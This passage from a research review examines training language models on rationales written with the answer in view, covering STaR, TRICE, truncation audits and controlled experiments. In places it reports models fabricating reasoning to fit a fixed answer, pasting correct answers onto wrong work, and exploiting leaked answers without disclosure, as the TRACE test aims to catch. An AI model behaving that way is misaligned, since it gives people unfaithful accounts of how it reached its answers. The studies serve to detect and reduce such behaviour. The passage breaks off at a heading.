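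TRICE can also learn from wrong attempts. It subtracts β times the gradient of each new attempt from the gradient of the rationale in memory, where β is the model's estimated success rate on the current batch. At a success rate of 90%, a correct new attempt then gets a tenth of its normal weight, and the model becomes less likely to repeat a wrong one. The subtraction doesn't change the average gradient, because the gradients of a model's own unfiltered attempts average to zero, but it makes the gradient much less noisy as the model improves.

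### The guide that pasted in the answer

Before settling on this design, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues tried reweighted wake-sleep, which trains a guide together with the model. It draws several rationales from the guide, weights each by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the guide, and trains both the guide and the model on the weighted set. In principle, these importance weights correct the error in the worked example.

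In practice, the rationales first shrank until they were empty. A rationale's weight is the product of one ratio per token (a word or part of a word). When the guide and the model differ, most of these ratios are a little below 1, and a small sample tends to miss the rare large ones. If a typical ratio were 0.98, a rationale of 20 tokens would have a weight of 0.67 and one of 200 tokens would have a weight of 0.018. The short one would count 38 times as much, even if the two were equally good.

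Careful tuning sometimes prevented the collapse, but then the guide wrote almost what the model would have written unaided, including the mistakes, and put the correct answer at the end. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. The house is now worth $200,000 and he has spent $130,000, so his profit is $70,000. Both the model and the guide took the new value to be $120,000 and calculated a loss of $10,000. The model gave that loss as its answer, but the guide answered 70,000.

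Phan, Hoffman and colleagues measured the pattern in one training run with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the guide's probability for a text and the model's. Up to the final-answer section, the divergence was about 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the guide's text was typically less than twice as likely under the guide as under the model. Within the final-answer section, it was 42.5 nats, a ratio of about 3 × 10¹⁸. Seeing the answer had hardly changed the reasoning, and they conclude that the guide was copying the answer rather than reasoning backwards from it.

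Such a text should get a very small importance weight, since the model would almost never write it. But reweighted wake-sleep rescales the weights within each small sample to sum to one. If every correct text in the sample has a pasted answer, those texts together receive the full training weight, however improbable each one is. This may partly explain why the weights did not prevent pasted answers.

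They trained this guide, whereas STaR prompts the model with a hint, so the two figures do not show how often a prompted model adds the given answer to reasoning that doesn't support it. There is some separate evidence on prompting. Given a hint, GPT-J wrote about capital cities and then gave the hinted answer about the center of town. Yao and colleagues say that in preliminary experiments, models given the answer often wrote wrong reasoning and then output the correct answer anyway. They give no figures, and neither do Singh and colleagues, who make a similar remark. On GSM8K, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues found that filling TRICE's memory using a prompt that included the answer led to slower progress and worse results, so they used attempts made without the answer instead. They give no figures for this either.

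### TRICE against STaR and rejection sampling

The main experiments used PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 tasks including logic puzzles, date calculations and judging film recommendations. Most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks had 150 training questions. The researchers kept the model's own parameters fixed and trained only a soft prompt, a series of vectors placed before the question. Rejection sampling here means drawing four attempts per question without showing the model the answer, then training on the correct ones.

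| | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers alone | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE without learning from wrong attempts | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% |

TRICE beat STaR by 10.8 points on BIG-Bench Hard and by 21.2 on GSM8K. It also found a correct rationale for nearly 99% of the training questions on both benchmarks, compared with 91.6% and 80.2% for STaR. The paper's discussion lists rejection sampling among the methods that TRICE outperforms, but on GSM8K rejection sampling scored 3.2 points higher than TRICE. Rejection sampling is the simplest method in the table, and it generates rationales without being given the answer.

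STaR's low scores are weak evidence against rationalization because STaR differs from TRICE in too many other ways. STaR takes the single most likely rationale for each question and trains on the same set for many steps, whereas TRICE samples varied rationales and keeps replacing them. The researchers think STaR memorized its small set of rationales. By the end of training, it could reproduce them almost word for word on 19 of the 27 tasks, so its next round of attempts would have produced much the same text.

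Learning from wrong attempts accounts for another 5 points of TRICE's lead on BIG-Bench Hard. It mattered most on a yes-or-no task about who is telling the truth. TRICE got 99% of the questions right, while STaR, rejection sampling and TRICE without wrong attempts all scored between 48% and 51%, which is about chance. Half of all bad arguments pass the filter on such a task, so it is plausible that a model needs to train on its wrong attempts to distinguish good arguments from those that reach the right answer by luck.

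TRICE and STaR also differed less in their use of the answer than their names suggest. On BIG-Bench Hard, TRICE filled its memory using STaR's rationalization prompt, which gave the answer after the words "The answer is" and then told the model to think step by step. On GSM8K, STaR apparently fell back on the guide that TRICE used there, which was not given the answer. If so, STaR involved no rationalization on GSM8K. Isolating the effect of rationalization would have required running STaR with and without it.

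### Self-training as expectation-maximization

The derivation also connects these methods to expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical procedure for data with hidden parts. EM alternates between an E-step, which uses the current model to work out the posterior over the hidden parts, and an M-step, which trains the model on that posterior. Singh and colleagues describe ReST-EM, their loop of sampling, filtering and training, in these terms. With rewards of 0 and 1, its E-step gives exactly the posterior above, using only answer-blind samples.

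In EM, any distribution *q* over rationales gives a lower bound on log *p*(*y* | *x*), and the gap between the two is the divergence of *q* from the posterior. When *q* is the posterior, the gap is zero, so an M-step that raises the bound cannot lower the model's chance of a correct answer. Xu (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, proves a version of this for reinforcement learning, where the expected reward never falls if the E-step is exact.

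The guarantee does not hold for an unweighted guide. In the worked example, the model's true chance of a correct answer is 10.1%, but the bound built from the guide is only 1.1%, a gap of about 2.2 nats. Training could raise that bound while the true chance fell. For this reason, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues describe STaR as a biased form of EM.

They identify a second bias, unrelated to hints. The STaR paper justifies its method as a way to maximize *p*(*y* | *x*), whereas TRICE maximizes the logarithm of that probability. The gradient of *p*(*y* | *x*) is *p*(*y* | *x*) times the gradient of its logarithm, so STaR's objective weights each question in proportion to how often the model already solves it. Other things being equal, a question the model solves 90% of the time has 900 times the influence of one it solves once in a thousand tries. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou,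 Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that rejection sampling and GRPO weight questions by accuracy in a similar way.

Rationalization was meant to repair this weakness, but Yao and colleagues reduce it without showing the model the answer. They vary the number of attempts per question, based on how often the model succeeds and how much each success would change the model. On mathematics problems, this made training converge two to four times faster than giving every question the same number of attempts. It still can't help with a question the model never solves, because no attempt yields a sample from the posterior.

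### Restoring the weights, or doing without them

Some later methods keep both the guide and the weights. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) applies such weights to reasoning about actions, where the guide is given the action the model should learn to predict. Zhou, Liu and colleagues give their guide a hint containing the answer, and they address two problems from the TRICE experiments. First, they train the guide on attempts the model made without seeing the answer, weighting each by how often it leads to a correct answer, so the guide has examples of sound reasoning to imitate. Second, they make the weights less extreme by using the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, which is the typical ratio per token, instead of their product. Modern reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and a product of that many ratios varies wildly.

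The softening weakens the penalty. Averaged over a thousand tokens, the 43-nat gap that exposed the TRICE guide would reduce a rationale's weight only to 0.96. But Zhou, Liu and colleagues multiply this weight by a second factor. They give the reasoning to the model without the hint, have it write several final answers, and count how many are correct. Reasoning that arrives at a loss of $10,000 should mostly produce the answer −10,000, so it would receive almost no weight, regardless of the answer the guide had been given.

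Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Token Rationality Optimization*, prove the same identity between the gradient and the posterior, but they reverse the correction by treating the model with the answer in its prompt as the target. They base this on describing posterior rationales as those the model would write if it already knew the answer. This description equates selecting with prompting, which Yao and colleagues reject. The model writes solutions without seeing the answer, a filter keeps the correct ones, and at each position training favours the tokens that become more likely when the answer is in the prompt.

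In the worked example, a model that fully succeeded would match the guide and put 60% of its weight on the text that assumes the answer. The method is safer than this example suggests, because every solution and every alternative token comes from the answer-blind model, which rarely writes such a text. For each of five Qwen models, the method beat GRPO by 0.9 to 3.4 points on the average of six mathematics benchmarks. The answer can evidently help pick out good steps in reasoning that the model wrote without it.

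Xu drops importance weights because they vary so much over long texts, and gets results close to GRPO's or better in most comparisons. These results give little support to STaR's omission of the weights, because Xu's weights would correct for the difference between the current model and a slightly older copy of itself, neither of which sees the answer. Omitting a correction does less damage when the two distributions are close.

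*Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization* (Lee, Kveton and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for unweighted rationalization. It compares three ways of obtaining rationales in the same EM-style training loop: rejection sampling, STaR, and a method that shows the model the answer to every question. The paper acknowledges the mismatch between training and use but applies no weights. The models had to explain and predict the ratings people gave to chatbot responses and summaries. Showing every answer gave the highest accuracy in 22 of 25 comparisons on the responses and 15 of 20 on the summaries. STaR was usually second, and rejection sampling remained less accurate overall than showing every answer, even with up to five attempts. An earlier version of the paper reports the same order on multiple-choice questions.

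The design is much cleaner than the TRICE comparison because the training loop stays the same. But the three methods still train on different numbers of questions, and the size of some gains raises doubts about what the models learned. When one model with seven billion parameters rated the accuracy of summaries, it matched people's ratings 8.5% of the time before training, 10.4% after rejection sampling and 71.4% after seeing every answer. That jump more likely comes from learning which ratings people tend to give than from learning to reason about summaries. Rejection sampling can teach little about people's ratings because it discards nearly every question on which the model's rating differs from theirs. Training a model on the ratings alone would show how much the rationales contributed, but the published results include no such model. Lee, Kveton and colleagues leave mathematical reasoning,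 where a rating scale cannot help, to future work.

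## Checking answer-conditioned rationales for errors and for signs of the answer

Accuracy after training measures the reasoning in answer-conditioned rationales only indirectly. Several researchers have instead examined the rationales themselves, some looking for mistakes and others for signs that the model had seen the answer.

### Comparing rationales with reference reasoning

*Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* (2026) compares models' rationales, step by step, with reference reasoning for two datasets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Both contain multi-hop questions, which take several facts to answer. For example, naming the city where the director of *Casablanca* was born requires knowing that Michael Curtiz directed the film and that he was born in Budapest. HotpotQA marks the sentences that support each answer, and an extension called R4C shows how those sentences connect. MuSiQue's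 questions often require longer chains of facts.

Each model first answered the questions unaided. It then received the correct answers and explained them, with or without supporting evidence. The rationales frequently failed to match the reference reasoning, even on questions the model had answered correctly by itself. So restricting these rationales to questions the model can already answer isn't enough to make them reliable.

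Incorrect rationales commonly left out key facts, followed faulty reasoning, or added irrelevant material. In the *Casablanca* example, a model might write that the film's director was born in Budapest without identifying him. It might reach Budapest through an actor who did not direct the film, or add a sentence about the film's Academy Awards. All of these rationales end in "Budapest", so the correctness filter keeps them. The sentence about awards is probably harmless, but a model that learns to leave out the director's name is skipping the step it will need when it isn't given the answer.

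Some mismatches may not be errors. A question can have more than one sound route to its answer, and a writer may leave out a fact that seems too obvious. R4C partly allows for this by recording several reference derivations for a question.

Supplying the evidence made rationales on HotpotQA/R4C substantially more accurate, which suggests that many of the errors there came from facts the model lacked or got wrong. The benefit on MuSiQue was weaker and less consistent, possibly because its reasoning chains are longer and a model that has all the facts still has to connect them correctly. *HOP, UNION, GENERATE* (2023) also found MuSiQue harder in a related task, which was to pick out the sentences that support an answer without having seen examples with such sentences marked.

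If the developer adds evidence to the prompt but removes it before training, the model is trained to state facts that it may not have learned, which is another form of train-inference mismatch. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* concludes that developers should not treat answer-conditioned rationales as automatically reliable training data. Measuring how much the errors in these rationales harm a trained model requires a training experiment.

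### Disturbing the question while the answer stays fixed

Jiang, Xu and colleagues found in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) that small changes to a question can also introduce errors into the rationale for an answer. In their method, MATCHA, the model states its answer first and then reasons step by step. The answer is the model's own guess rather than one from an answer key, but the model still has to justify a conclusion it has already written down.

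MATCHA inserts stray fragments of text into the question, equal to about a fifth of its length. It estimates how each fragment affects the output and replaces the most influential ones with fragments that should disrupt the reasoning without changing the answer. One language model checks that the question still means the same thing, and another, GPT-3.5, compares the new reasoning with the original. The attack succeeds when the answer is still correct but GPT-3.5 judges the reasoning wrong.

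In one problem, Jessica spends $10.22 on a cat toy and $11.73 on a cage. Qwen2.5-7B correctly gave the total as $21.95. But a stray fragment had split the first price, and in its reasoning the model misread that price as $10.25 and got $21.98. It then wrote that "money is typically rounded to the nearest cent" and went back to $21.95. The remark about rounding is true, but it doesn't explain the three-cent difference.

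A different kind of successful attack used a problem about three children with 16 balloons between them. DeepSeek-R1-7B mistook a stray fragment for a fourth child with two more balloons, calculated 18, and pointed out that this did not match the stated answer. MATCHA counts both this case and Qwen's as successes, although only Qwen invented a reason to keep its answer.

When Llama-3-8B had to answer before reasoning, it solved only 16.1% of GSM8K's word problems, or about 212. After the attack, it still gave the right answer with sound reasoning on 39.0% of those. On another 14.7% it gave the right answer with faulty reasoning, and on the rest it no longer gave the right answer. So about 27% of the answers that stayed correct came with a bad rationale. Random fragments alone produced a right answer with faulty reasoning on 10.0% of the problems, so choosing the fragments carefully added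 only about ten cases. Qwen2.5-7B was much less prone to this, with a rate of 4.0% under the full attack.

These rates are uncertain because GPT-3.5, the judge, agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time, and its errors alone could account for many of the apparent successes. Jiang and colleagues also report that commonsense reasoning is especially fragile, but their commonsense dataset, StrategyQA, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model guessing at random would still get about half of them right.

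They interpret the results as evidence for their Decoupling Hypothesis, that a model's correct answers are not causally tied to its reasoning. But the results can't establish this for models that reason first, because in the experiment the answer comes before the reasoning and so cannot depend on it. The results are more relevant to rationalization, where the conclusion is also fixed in advance. A model that is rationalizing can make a mistake, detect that its steps lead to a different answer, and still end with the right one.

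### Cutting an explanation short

A rationale without errors can still show signs that it was written with the answer in view. For instance, a solution to a word problem might mention the total before calculating it. One way to detect this is to cut the rationale off at different points, make the model answer immediately each time, and see how early it gives the correct answer.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) introduced this test, called TRACE, to catch models that exploit a loophole, such as an answer leaked in a problem's ID, without mentioning it. Exploiting a loophole takes less reasoning than solving the problem, so a model that uses one can answer correctly after only a small part of its written reasoning.

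In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) applied the test to language models that explain problems to students. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote explanations for 1,000 GSM8K problems, first from the question alone, then with the correct answer in a "teacher-only" note, and then with a wrong answer in the note. The prompts with a note included an instruction to write as if deriving the answer from the problem. Developers who generate rationales for training often give a similar instruction.

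The researchers cut each explanation after 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length. At each cut they told the model to stop reasoning and give its answer. Let *p*(*f*) be 1 if the answer is correct after a fraction *f* of the text, and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) of *p* against *f*, with straight lines between the five points:

AUC = ∑ (*fⱼ₊₁* − *fⱼ*) · [*p*(*fⱼ*) + *p*(*fⱼ₊₁*)] / 2

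The maximum is 0.9, because the first cut comes at 10%. If the model answers correctly only from the 75% mark onwards, the score is 0.25 × ½ + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375. If it needs the complete explanation, the score is 0.125. A higher score means the correct answer was available earlier in the explanation.

The median score was 0.375 for explanations written from the question alone and 0.900 for those written with the correct key. This difference does not establish that the explanations gave the answer away, because the key was still in the prompt during the test. The model could get the answer from the prompt whatever the explanation contained, and it answered correctly without any explanation in 998 of the 1,000 cases.

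Shen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the same explanations after removing the key from the prompt, and the median fell back to 0.375.

| Explanation written from | Prompt during the test | Correct with no explanation | Correct after 10% | Correct after 100% | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | Question alone | 11.6% | 11.3% | 78.4% | 0.375 |
| Question and key | Question and key | 99.8% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 0.900 |
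| Question and key | Question alone | 11.6% | 12.6% | 89.6% | 0.375 |

The last row is the relevant one for training data, since developers also delete the answer before training on a rationale. By this measure, the model's explanations revealed the answer hardly any earlier when it had seen the answer key. On the 746 problems where both explanations reached the correct answer, the average difference in AUC was −0.0086, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

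However, the model could solve those 746 problems unaided, whereas STaR's rationalization step applies to problems that the model has failed. Here the model solved 782 problems alone and 891 with the key. It solved 746 both ways, so it solved 145 only with the key, and the comparison leaves out all of these.

The full results give some indication of what happened on the harder problems. With the key removed from the test, explanations written with it led to a correct answer at one or more cuts on 916 problems, compared with 833 for explanations written without it. Most of this difference comes from explanations that worked only when complete. Shen and colleagues think the key helped the model finish its explanations correctly. That may be right, but the complete text includes the final answer, so an explanation with bad arithmetic and the key's answer pasted on at the end would produce the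 same pattern. The guide in the TRICE experiments wrote text of this kind, and the truncation test could not have distinguished it from a real calculation that finishes on its last line.

A low score therefore shows only that the rationale doesn't reveal the answer early. Peng and colleagues look for subtler signs of the answer, including copied words and unnatural patterns of uncertainty as the model writes.

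The wrong keys, each the correct answer plus one, provide more direct evidence of the key's influence. With them, the model's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 61.3%, and 272 of its 387 wrong responses ended in the planted number. The key therefore influenced the model's answers, even though early signs of the answer were hard to find when the key was correct. The model still reached the correct answer on 613 problems, so it was often doing the calculation and not just justifying the number it had been given.

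In 80 cases, the model had the correct answer in its prompt and answered correctly after 10% of its explanation, but wrongly after all of it. The mistakes in the explanation evidently influenced the model more than the answer in the prompt did. An explanation can therefore affect a model's answer even when the model doesn't need it to answer correctly.

Shen and colleagues tested one small model on one set of problems with numerical answers. A stronger model might rely less on the answer key because it can solve more of the problems, or it might be better at writing convincing rationales for wrong answers.

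### Selecting text that looks independent

The tutor's prompt included an instruction not to reveal the source of the answer. Khanna and colleagues included a similar instruction in the prompt for their cybersecurity classifier, then used a larger model to judge whether each rationale about a security alert read as genuine, independent analysis.

The judge's scoring instructions define genuineness almost entirely by how the text reads. A rationale gets the lowest score if it mentions being told the answer, cites no specific values from the alert, breaks off early, or opens with a phrase like "We need to" or "Let me". Plenty of reasoning written without seeing the answer starts with such phrases, so the judge would reject some text for sounding like a model working through a problem. To score 3, which was enough for training, a rationale has to examine several parts of the alert and cite specific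 values.

Such a judge can remove obviously useless rationales, but its instructions don't include checking whether the cited values match the alert or whether the same evidence would support the opposite label.

Human raters can also accept formulaic rationales. In *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision* (2020), models explained why a new fact makes a statement more or less likely. For example, if four people by the water are in Egypt, they are less likely to be near the ocean. Human raters considered 160 of the best model's rationales explanatory. The researchers reread these and found that almost all followed a few patterns that are "trivial to generate" once one knows whether the fact strengthens or weakens the statement.

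Language models can miss even simple mistakes when the final answer is right, which it normally is in an answer-conditioned rationale. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested them on mathematics solutions with correct answers but trivial flaws in the reasoning. Leading models solved nearly all the problems, yet some scored as low as 48% at grading the flawed solutions. People were only 6% worse at grading than at solving. The models often worked out the answer themselves and checked that it matched instead of verifying each step. Sometimes they identified an odd step but made up a justification for it.

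A judge's approval may also depend little on the rationale. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), a model decided whether some evidence supported a proposed answer. Removing the rationale changed the share of answers the model accepted by at most three percentage points on each of three datasets. Factual errors in the rationale had a larger effect, so a judge like this can catch some bad rationales.

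Khanna and colleagues had a related problem when they used a model to read each alert, the classifier's reasoning and its verdict, and estimate the chance that the verdict was correct. Without training for this task, the model gave nearly the same confidence every time, about 0.73, so they could not use it to pick out reliable verdicts. Training fixed this. They used a larger model to judge the rationales, but only instructed it without training it for the job. They also did not test it separately or run self-training without it, so its contribution is unknown.

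A developer could adapt the wrong-key test to check the judge by asking for two rationales about the same alert, one arguing that it is malicious and the other that it is benign, and submitting both for scoring. If both regularly scored 4, the score would not indicate which conclusion the evidence supports.

Selecting for appearance can lower accuracy, as an earlier step in the same project shows. Khanna and colleagues used an automatic optimizer to write the classifier's instructions. Optimizing only for accuracy produced instructions that scored 87.5% on validation data by applying fixed cut-offs, such as calling an alert benign if the program was common enough. They rejected these instructions because the rules were brittle and the explanations didn't help analysts. They then had a judge reward instructions that encouraged broad reasoning and avoided rigid thresholds, and accuracy fell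 to 72.0%. If a few cut-offs can predict the labels this accurately, a rationale that weighs many kinds of evidence may read well but misdescribe what separates the malicious alerts from the benign ones.

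## A controlled comparison of answer-conditioned and answer-blind training data

Neither a reader nor a judge can tell from a rationale what a model will learn from it. Lee and colleagues tested this by training copies of one model on two sets of rationales, which were produced in the same way except for the prompt. The same model wrote both sets for the same problems, and both passed the same correctness filter.

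### The design

The experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. The model attempted each mathematics problem twice with an ordinary instruction to solve it, and twice with a prompt that added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that reaches it. For each problem, Lee and colleagues kept the first rationale with a correct final answer from each prompt. They kept only the problems that had such a rationale from both prompts, which left 935 problems with one answer-blind and one answer-conditioned rationale each.

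Lee and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind rationales and another on the answer-conditioned ones, giving both only the question as input. Training took one pass through the data, with only about 20 parameter updates. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on problems outside the training set.

Because the rationales come in pairs, this design avoids a confound in the STaR results, where adding rationalization also added harder questions.

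### The cost of showing the answer

| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| The two hardest levels of MATH-500 | 92.6% | 72.5% | 20.1 |
| Minerva, university-level problems | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, hard competition problems | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

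The penalty is large and varies little across the three runs. On MATH-500 it was 15.6, 16.6 and 16.4 points. On AIME it stayed between 26.7 and 28.3 points, even with only 60 problems.

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so training on the answer-blind rationales produced no measurable improvement. That isn't surprising, since the rationales were the model's own solutions to problems it could already solve. The experiment therefore measures damage to an existing skill and doesn't show how much a weaker model might gain.

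Training on the dataset's reference solutions gave 90.8%, below the answer-blind result but well above the answer-conditioned one. This comparison is looser because that model trained on a full collection covering several subjects, not on the 935 problems.

Length does not explain the penalty. The answer-conditioned rationales were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind rationale to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart and trained again. Accuracy after training on the shortened rationales was 95.0%.

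Roughly half of the 16-point penalty reflects worse answers, and much of the rest comes from responses that never reach a usable answer. On problems that both models completed, the penalty was 9.5, 9.1 and 7.3 points in the three runs. In one run, the answer-blind model completed its reasoning and gave a readable final answer on 496 of the 500 problems, while the answer-conditioned model did so on 458. The penalty was largest when responses were limited to 8,000 tokens, but it persisted at 32,000.

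### Answers that come too early

The two sets of rationales differ visibly in where the answer first appears. Lee and colleagues define the answer-first rate, or AFR, as the share of rationales that state the correct answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. Their measure of the prompt's effect is the change in this rate:

ΔAFR = AFR(answer-conditioned) − AFR(answer-blind)

For Qwen3-8B, AFR was 46.8% with the answer in the prompt and about 26% without it, so ΔAFR was 20.8 points. The answer-blind figure is well above zero because the model solves some easy problems in a few lines and then goes on checking. The gap was wider at the very start, where the answer appeared within the first 5% of the text in 41.9% of the answer-conditioned rationales and 13.3% of the answer-blind ones. Most of the early statements in the answer-conditioned rationales therefore came before the model could have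 done much work.

Shen and colleagues found hardly any such effect in their tutor's explanations. They used a smaller model and easier problems, but they also told the tutor to write as if it were deriving the answer, whereas Lee and colleagues asked for reasoning that reaches a given answer.

A developer can calculate ΔAFR from a small sample of rationales before any training. Lee and colleagues did this for eight reasoning models, then trained each model on its own rationales.

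| Model | ΔAFR | MATH-500 before training | After answer-blind training | After answer-conditioned training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% | 7.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 12.2 |
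| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4% | 92.2% | 74.6% | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2 |

The models' order by ΔAFR nearly matches their order by lost accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96. Each extra point of ΔAFR went with roughly one more point of lost accuracy. For four of the models, Lee and colleagues predicted the penalty before they had the results: 24.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 7.5 for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 17.4 for Nemotron and 10.1 for GLM. All four predictions were slightly too low but within the stated margin of about nine points.

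The correlation is based on only eight models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Lee and colleagues left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had by far the largest ΔAFR, at 45.5. Both copies of it scored below 5% after training because they rambled without answering, so it can't test the correlation at the high end. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model at the low end, is also hard to interpret, because answer-blind training lowered its score by 12 points, ten times as much as showing it the answer did. Leaving that model out hardly changes the correlation, though.

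Training on answer-conditioned rationales improved only the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which gained 2.8 points over its untrained version. Answer-blind training on the same problems gained about 10 points, but a developer who tried only the answer-conditioned method would have counted it a success.

### One line does most of the damage

A correlation between models doesn't establish that early answers cause the harm. To test this, Lee and colleagues divided Qwen3-8B's answer-conditioned rationales into the 438 that stated the answer in the first 20% and the 497 that didn't, and trained a separate copy on each group. Early answers might simply be commoner on easy problems, which might teach less. They therefore also trained two copies on the answer-blind rationales for the same two groups of problems. One run gave these scores on MATH-500:

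| Training rationales | Problems with an early answer | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-conditioned | 64.2% | 86.2% |
| Answer-blind | 94.0% | 94.8% |

The choice of problems made almost no difference when the rationales were answer-blind. With answer-conditioned rationales, the early group scored 22.0 points lower. Subtracting the 0.8-point difference between the answer-blind copies leaves 21.2 points, and the average over three runs was 16.9. The rationales without an early answer still lowered the score by 8.6 points, so stating the answer early accounts for much of the harm but not all.

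In a more precise follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues took the 438 early-answer rationales, deleted only the line where the answer first appeared in each (typically 302 characters, or about 1.4% of the text), and trained again. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, which closed 83% of the gap with the answer-blind copy.

Lee and colleagues describe the answer-conditioned rationales as reasoning backwards from the answer, but the deletion suggests a narrower problem. Removing one line would not turn backwards arguments into derivations, yet the remaining text was fairly good training data. The most harmful thing the model learned seems to have been to announce an answer before working it out. This is a train-inference mismatch, because in use the model has no answer to copy. The remaining gap of about five points could partly reflect poor reasoning in the rest of the text.

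The model trained on answer-conditioned data learned, to some extent, to state its answer early. When solving MATH-500 problems without seeing any answers, it stated its eventual answer in the first 20% of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, against 36.5% for the answer-blind model. On problems that all three models, including the untrained one, had solved, the difference was 9.4 points. But the answer-conditioned model also wrote longer responses, so the first 20% contained more text. Using a fixed number of characters instead reduced that difference to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

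Stating the answer early is also associated with the failure to finish. The copy trained on the 438 early-answer rationales gave no usable answer on 15.4% of the test problems, compared with 1.6% for the copy trained on the other 497. Perhaps a model that works towards an answer learns to stop when it gets there, while one that starts with the answer has no such signal. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

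### The instruction or the visible answer?

The answer-conditioned prompt in the main experiment included both the answer and an instruction to write reasoning that reaches it. Lee and colleagues separated the effects of the two by comparing several prompts, including two neutral ones that did not instruct the model to argue towards the answer. They attribute the harm more to the instruction than to the mere presence of the answer.

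Another prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the result from scratch and reveal it only at the end. This recovered about 11 of the 16 points lost, without discarding any training examples. The prompt's AFR fell between those of the answer-blind and original answer-conditioned prompts. A developer who has to show the answer can avoid most of the loss by changing a sentence in the prompt, but the remaining 5 points or so are more than most training methods can recover on a test like MATH-500.

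In *Stepwise-Querying*, Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) also found a penalty, but a smaller one. They studied distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on text from a stronger "teacher". They compared students trained on the teacher's ordinary reasoning with students trained on its explanations of an answer. The students trained on explanations scored lower in all 16 combinations of two teachers, two students and four tests of mathematics and programming, by 2.6 points on average. They still scored higher in every case than the same models without this training.

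The teachers in this study were explaining their own earlier answers, some of them wrong, so the study doesn't repeat the experiment by Lee and colleagues. In a third condition, the teacher saw its earlier answer and a short outline, but the prompt described both as provisional and instructed the teacher to derive each step from the problem and correct any mistakes. This condition produced the best students in all 16 combinations. That result fits the view that a visible answer does less harm when the prompt doesn't instruct the model to defend it. However, the method also used a separate request for each step and screened the results for consistency, and either could have produced the gain.

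### Other students and other subjects

The harm persists when a different model is trained on the rationales. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on rationales from Nemotron and GLM, the penalties were 14.8 and 10.2 points, respectively. The penalty averaged 6.9 points when the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B was trained on Qwen3-8B's rationales, but this average is very uncertain because the three runs gave 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0.

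In programming, the "answer" was a reference program, and a solution was correct if it passed the tests. Training on 379 pairs of solutions produced a penalty of 9.5 points on one set of programming tasks and 9.2 on another. The early sign of the answer, a copied fragment of the reference program, appeared in the first 20% of the reasoning in 13.0% of answer-conditioned solutions and 1.3% of answer-blind ones.

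The penalty disappeared on two multiple-choice tests, where neither difference between the models was distinguishable from zero. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer-conditioned model scored 40.2% and the answer-blind one 37.6%. On MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, they scored 54.0% and 54.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm is limited to tasks that need a multi-step derivation.

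Those two models had trained on mathematics, however, so the result shows only that bad mathematical rationales did not spoil their answers to multiple-choice questions. It doesn't show what training on answer-conditioned rationales for such questions would do. Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* by training three small students on rationales from DeepSeek V4 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten choices per question.

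When the teacher saw the correct answer to every question, its rationales degraded the students' performance, even though the baseline kept the teacher's wrong answers and every answer-conditioned rationale was written with the correct answer in view. The prompt had also told the teacher to write "as if you were solving the question from scratch", with natural uncertainty and self-correction. Such an instruction is evidently not always enough to prevent the problem, which can also occur with multiple-choice questions.

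### Problems the model cannot solve

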